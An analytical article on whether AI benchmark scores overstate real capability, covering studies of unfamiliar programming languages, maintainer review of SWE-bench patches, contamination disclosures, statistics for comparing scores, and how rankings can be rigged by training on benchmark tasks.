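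Mathematicians at the First Proof project avoid this problem by grading ordinary written proofs. First Proof (2026) tested AI systems in October on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven on its own and nine in a harness that called it repeatedly. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025, although downloadable models had appeared from general benchmarks to be only about four months behind. Ten problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the systems used different harnesses. But the result suggests that benchmark scores may overstate some models' ability more than others', which is the kind of inflation Ho and colleagues designed their test to find.

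These results show that the leading models do more than repeat what they have seen. Their skill could still be narrow and come from enormous practice, which Lean makes easy to provide because it checks proofs automatically. Sutskever's first student could also have solved a contest problem that nobody had seen before. Astra's proofs are strong evidence that it can do research mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can run a project or advise a customer.

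### Unfamiliar programming languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for programming tasks that AI developers would have no reason to train on. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in five deliberately strange languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. These languages are useless for business and rare in public code. They counted 684,596 Python projects on GitHub, but 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for a language whose programs resemble Shakespeare plays.

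The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, the highest score was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could run its program and revise it up to five times. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. The prompts included documentation for each language, and adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

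The 89-point gap shows that a perfect score on Python problems doesn't mean a model can program in any language it has a manual for. It is much harder to say how much of the gap comes from lack of practice, because the languages were designed to be awkward. An experienced Python programmer would also struggle to write a sorting algorithm in Brainfuck, particularly with so few chances to revise it. Rarity can't be the only cause, since GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects on GitHub, than in Brainfuck, which has over 2,000.

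The experiment also can't separate the effects of benchmark-targeted training from those of ordinary training. Python is common on the internet and important to customers, so models would be better at Python even if no coding benchmark had existed. A fairer test of whether coding skill carries over between languages would use a new language that people find about as easy as Python but that has no public code. If models did nearly as well in it, the difficulty of Brainfuck would explain their poor results in that language.

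### Code that maintainers would reject

Most users care more about whether a model's work is good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. A summary of the study on daily.dev gives the sample as 296 changes, reviewed by four maintainers from three projects.

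METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Because maintainers sometimes disagree or turn down good work, METR adjusted for this by having them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. At that gap, a model that scored 60% would have about 36% of its changes accepted. Maintainers rejected many changes for basic errors in what the code did, not only for its style.

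This is the clearest evidence that a frontier score can overstate useful work, but the gap alone is weak evidence of targeted training. The tests check less than a maintainer does, so some gap would exist even if every developer had ignored SWE-bench. Targeting should make the gap grow, because scores would rise faster than the quality of the code. The study found that acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, as we would expect if Sutskever's explanation were right. METR's researchers consider this trend much less certain than the gap itself, and it has other possible causes. For instance, as models begin to pass harder tasks, they may produce larger changes that give a reviewer more to object to.

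METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The agents had one chance, whereas a human programmer would receive the maintainer's comments and try again. The models tested also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current models may do better.

### Whether targeting explains the economic lag

Software is a good place to check Sutskever's claim about the economic lag, because models score highly on coding tests and programmers adopted them early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The gains evidently shrink between writing code and delivering software that people use.

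Poor code would explain this pattern. If maintainers reject half of the changes that pass the tests, a team has to review two, on average, to get one it can use. But the pattern could also arise with excellent code. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time a release takes, and planning, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, a release still takes 64% as long as before, so a team can produce only about 56% more releases in the same time. More releases don't guarantee more downloads either, since people may already have all the apps they want.

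Unreliability is another possible cause. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a job of 20 independent steps only 36% of the time. Its score of 95% on single steps would be accurate, but a company still couldn't trust it to do the job unsupervised. At work, models also often lack context that an employee would have, such as why a customer wanted a feature or what the team tried last year. Benchmarks supply the context a task requires in the prompt or the project files. Many firms have also barely begun to use AI, which would limit its total effect however good the models were.

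Several of these causes probably operate together, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark-targeted training | Models do much worse on new tasks that people find as hard as the benchmark's, even with clear instructions and the same kind of grading |
| Slow adoption | Firms that use AI heavily gain about as much as the scores suggest, but there are few such firms |
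| Review bottlenecks | Finished work of good quality waits for approval, and adding reviewers raises output |
| Unreliability | Success falls steeply as jobs get longer, including on the benchmark's own kind of task |
| Missing context | Success rises sharply when the model gets the documents and feedback an employee would have |

Ho and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of how much targeting might contribute. Taken at face value, it puts models only two or three months behind the level that their scores on reported benchmarks suggest. That is too short a delay to explain what Sutskever called a dramatic lag, but the true figure may be larger because their test can't detect inflation common to all models. METR's gap of 24 points is large enough to matter commercially, but incomplete tests and missing feedback contribute to it, and targeting may too.

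The most informative experiment would compare two models with the same benchmark scores, one of which had been trained much more on tasks like those in the benchmarks. Similar teams would use them for the same work, with the same documents and reviewers. If the model with less of this training proved more useful, targeting benchmarks would explain part of the lag, and the difference in usefulness would show how much. If the two proved equally useful but both were less useful than their scores suggested, the cause would more likely be the workplace, or weaknesses in both models that the benchmarks don't test. Developers could run this experiment on their own checkpoints, since they know what each one was trained on.

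## How to read a capability claim

Readers outside a laboratory can't run that experiment. They have the published scores and other people's findings about the model. Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 82% on a coding benchmark and can therefore do much of a programmer's work. The claim rests on four inferences, and different kinds of targeting undermine different ones.

| Inference | What can break it | What would support it |
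|---|---|---|
| The model scores 82% on these tasks with this harness | Publishing the best of several runs or harnesses; a grader that passes bad work | An outside tester gets a similar score under stated conditions |
| It would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind | Test questions in the training data; choosing checkpoints by their scores on these tasks | Private tasks, newly written tasks, or changed versions of old ones |
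| It is good at programming in general | Heavy practice on tasks built like the benchmark's | Tests with other formats, languages and sources |
| It is useful in a programmer's job | Training for what a program can grade and neglecting what users need | Trials in which people use the model for their own work |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out a similar chain for machine learning in general. A score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, and broader conclusions need more of them. For example, a reader can infer success on new tasks of the same kind if the test tasks are numerous, independent of the model, and drawn at random from a larger population. A conclusion about programming in general would need further assumptions.

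Good evidence for every step of a claim may not support the whole claim. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each step must also establish what the next one assumes. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model answers legal questions well when it has the relevant text. A law firm separately finds that its lawyers write good memos with a research tool built on that model. Both findings may be correct, but the tool has to find its own sources and the lawyers fix its mistakes, so the benchmark doesn't explain the firm's result. The firm doesn't need the benchmark, because it has tested what it cares about. In a real case Reynolds cites, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

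### What each kind of evidence can miss

Private tasks guard well against memorised answers, but a developer that gets scores back every week can still use them to choose checkpoints and data mixtures. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a reused test can give a valid estimate, but the margin of error may be much wider. A tester can slow this tuning by returning scores rarely or rounding them.

Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may store them and use them for training. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because it could read them. Wohnig and colleagues object that private benchmarks leave access, updates and scoring to the owner's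 discretion. They propose replacing a fixed share of the questions each round and publishing some of the retired ones, so that others can audit the test afterwards.

Newly written tasks are new only until developers collect data for the next model. A lower score on them also doesn't prove that anyone overfitted the old test, because the new test is slightly different. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, by following its original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. If years of tuning to the old test had caused this, the newest models' scores should have fallen at least as much as those of older models, but they fell less. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images.

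Changing a test's existing questions keeps the new version closer to the original than writing new questions would. *Section 6* of an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 83.2% on the original questions in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and 85.1% on reworked ones. Memorised answers therefore probably added little, unless the reworked questions were easier. Practice on similar charts would have helped with both versions, so this check can't detect it. Testers also can't always make good variants. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, another test that uses images, because many of the images were in the training data and equally difficult replacements were hard to make.

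Testing every model in the same harness makes scores comparable, but it can understate what a model does with the tools its developer trained it to use, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. Outside testers can choose the harness and publish disappointing results. However, they generally know no more about the training data than other readers do, and may pick tasks of a kind the model has practised heavily. Giving every model equal practice before testing would reduce this problem, but it requires access to the weights.

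Results from actual use are the most direct evidence of whether a model is useful, and benchmark averages can be a poor substitute. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 4,364 models on five benchmarks with simulated user preferences. For pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, the plain average picked the more helpful model 54% of the time according to one simulation and 48% according to another, which is about as good as chance. Giving more weight to the questions that predicted helpfulness raised these figures to 78% and 62%, so the benchmarks evidently contained useful information that the plain average missed. But the preferences came from programs that judged answers to a set of instructions, and people in a real workplace might rank the models differently.

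Trials with real users take months, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time they end. The results also apply best to workplaces like the one in the trial.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer's old model scores 70% on 500 public tasks and its new model scores 82%. A tester writes 200 fresh tasks of the same kind, and the models score 50% and 55% on them. The new model has gained 12 points on the public tasks and 5 on the fresh ones, a difference of 7 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of that difference is

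√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about −4 to +18 points. Targeting would produce a gap like this, but chance could too. The fresh gain alone has a standard error of 5 points, which makes it compatible both with no improvement at all and with the full 12 points.

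The tester can get more out of the same data, because both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the difference between two models' scores on one test:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between the models' results on individual tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's results, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. In the example, a ρ of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 5.7 points to 4.0, so the 7-point gap is 1.7 standard errors from zero, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

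More fresh tasks would help, but how many the tester needs depends on what "settle" means. The table assumes the 500 public tasks stay the same.

| Method | Fresh tasks for an observed 7-point gap to be just significant | Fresh tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as independent | About 890 | No number is enough |
| Using task-by-task results, with ρ = 0.5 | About 270 | About 950 |

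No number of fresh tasks is enough in the first row, because the public tasks alone contribute a standard error of 2.7 points and an 80% chance of detection requires a total standard error of at most 2.5. A tester who wants a reliable answer therefore needs the task-by-task results and nearly a thousand fresh tasks. Even that may be too few if many of the tasks come from the same few software projects, because related tasks provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

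Having each model attempt every task several times also helps. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repetition can't remove the luck of which tasks the test contains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

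The significance of a percentage-point gain also depends on the starting score. On the public tasks, the new model fails 40% less often than the old one (18% compared with 30%), while on the fresh tasks it fails only 10% less often. The public gain nearly doubles the odds of success, from 2.3 to 4.6. The same improvement in odds would raise the fresh score from 50% to about 66%, so when gains are measured in odds, the new model's fresh score is 11 points lower than the public gain would predict, rather than 7.

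The correction can also remove the sign of targeting. Suppose 40% of the fresh tasks are impossible because their tests are faulty. The models then solve 50 and 55 of every 60 solvable tasks, or 83% and 92%. The new model has halved its failures, a bigger improvement than on the public tasks. The tester should therefore check the fresh tasks for faults and run several other developers' models on both sets. If those models improve from one version to the next by similar amounts on both, the difficulty of the fresh tasks is less likely to explain the new model's smaller gain on them.

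A confirmed gap would show that part of the gain was specific to the public tasks, but not whether the cause was leaked questions, choosing checkpoints by their scores, or practice on close imitations. Practice on imitations could also leave no gap, since it would help with both sets.

### How rankings respond to targeting

Someone choosing between models may care only about their ranking, which can stay about the same despite a lot of inflation if every model's score is inflated by a similar amount. On the rebuilt ImageNet, for example, the models' order hardly changed even though all their scores fell. But a ranking can change when one developer targets a benchmark and the others don't.

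Many benchmarks combine several tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training for the model to rank first. One of its cases is BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models.

The answer depends on how the ranking combines the tasks. It may average the scores, or it may use a mean win rate. The mean win rate is the share of models that a given model equals or beats on each task, averaged across tasks.

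| Benchmark | Tasks | Median number needed to lead by average score | By mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |

A hypothetical benchmark with 24 tasks shows why win rate is harder to manipulate than average score. Suppose the leader scores 75% on every task and a middling model scores 50%, so the middling model trails by 25 points per task, or 600 in total. Training it to score 100% on a task gains 50 points, so training on 12 tasks closes the gap. Now suppose the leader beats 95% of models on every task and the middling model beats half of them. The middling model then trails by 45 points per task, or 1,080 in total, and winning a task still gains only about 50, so closing the gap takes 22 tasks. By average score, the trained model leads by 25 points on each task it was trained on, which offsets one task where it is still behind. By win rate it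 leads by only 5 points on each of those tasks, so it needs nine of them to offset one where it trails by 45.

Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and doesn't change its other scores or those of its rivals. In practice, training on the test data might produce less than a perfect score or make the model worse at other tasks, and either would make first place harder to reach. Training might also help with related tasks, as it did in the experiments on pretraining data, and then the model could reach first place by training on fewer tasks. The calculation covers training on the benchmark's own data, so it applies only loosely to a developer that makes new tasks in the same style.

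The medians also describe a typical model in the table, and a developer whose model is already near the top needs much less improvement to reach first place. On BBH, about 19% of the models could take first place by average score with 10 tasks or fewer, compared with 3% by mean win rate.

When models are ranked by mean win rate, adding or removing other models can change which one comes first. HELM originally ranked models this way, but a new version in 2025 used the average score instead, partly for this reason.

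### What developers disclose

Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, to see whether there was enough information about contamination, the extent of which they call train-test overlap. They found enough for nine. Four of those had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap or described how they filtered it out. The researchers proposed that any developer that publishes a score on a public test should also publish either the overlap or the training data. They give the example of GPT-4, which solved all ten programming problems in a set from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones that outsiders tried.

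At least one developer now discloses much more. The survey found no overlap analysis for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about four pages on removing test data from training, though a later card has less than one. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tried to measure how leaked data affected the score. According to *swe bench*, another page of the online digest, a Claude model compared each of Mythos Preview's fixes with the original fix and estimated the probability that it came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent solution would have. Mythos Preview kept its lead over the other models no matter how strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious fixes.

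This check is more informative than an overlap percentage, because a model may have seen a task and still be able to solve it without remembering the answer. But the check could miss a fix that uses a remembered idea in new code. In *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same digest, Anthropic also describes some leakage as inevitable despite its filters.

Other disclosures are harder to use. *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, a personal note published online, quotes a footnote from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that the model still led Opus 4.6 after it excluded problems with signs of memorisation. But it didn't identify those problems or publish a SWE-bench Pro score without them, only the full score of 64.3%. The note adds that OpenAI raised the issue when it released GPT-5.5 but didn't disclose whether its own model showed the same signs.

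Nearly all of this concerns contamination, and even the full proposal wouldn't cover newly made tasks that imitate a benchmark. Anthropic does address targeting in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, writing that the model isn't optimised for cyber tasks and that any such skill probably comes from its general capabilities. That helps, but it is general and covers only one subject. To judge a particular score, readers would need to know roughly how many training tasks resembled the benchmark, where they came from, and how often the developer consulted the score while deciding what to train on.

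### Dismissing a real gain

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a gain because the developer targeted the benchmark. In the worked example, the data can't rule out that the new model improved by the full 12 points on fresh tasks. Targeted practice is also an ordinary way to acquire a skill.

This mistake is most serious for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on thousands of exercises in finding security flaws, and its score on a cybersecurity benchmark jumps. If the model can now find flaws in real software, an attacker can use it, however poor it is at other kinds of programming. A sceptic who dismissed the jump as benchmaxxing would miss this danger. To show that a model is dangerous, evaluators need to show that the skill works on realistic targets, but the skill can be narrow.

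How much evidence a reader should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 20 times as bad as the burden of adding them. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the reported gain is real is more than 1 in 20. A company deciding whether to buy the same model for its programmers might reasonably want much better odds, so the same doubtful score could justify adding safeguards but not buying the model.

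A suspicious score can still be useful evidence. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro but notes that the model may have memorised some answers. The analysis keeps the result with that caveat and compares it with results from cybersecurity tests, where the model is on the trend or a few weeks ahead, and about level with GPT-5.5.

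Low scores on dangerous tasks need similar care. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's blog post about that model's system card, says Opus 5 is weaker at offensive cybersecurity and biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. This may well make the released model safer. But some models improve a lot after brief training on a task, so a low score without that training doesn't show how the model would perform if someone trained it further. A developer can find out by training a copy on such tasks under secure conditions and testing that copy too. This matters particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then do the training themselves.
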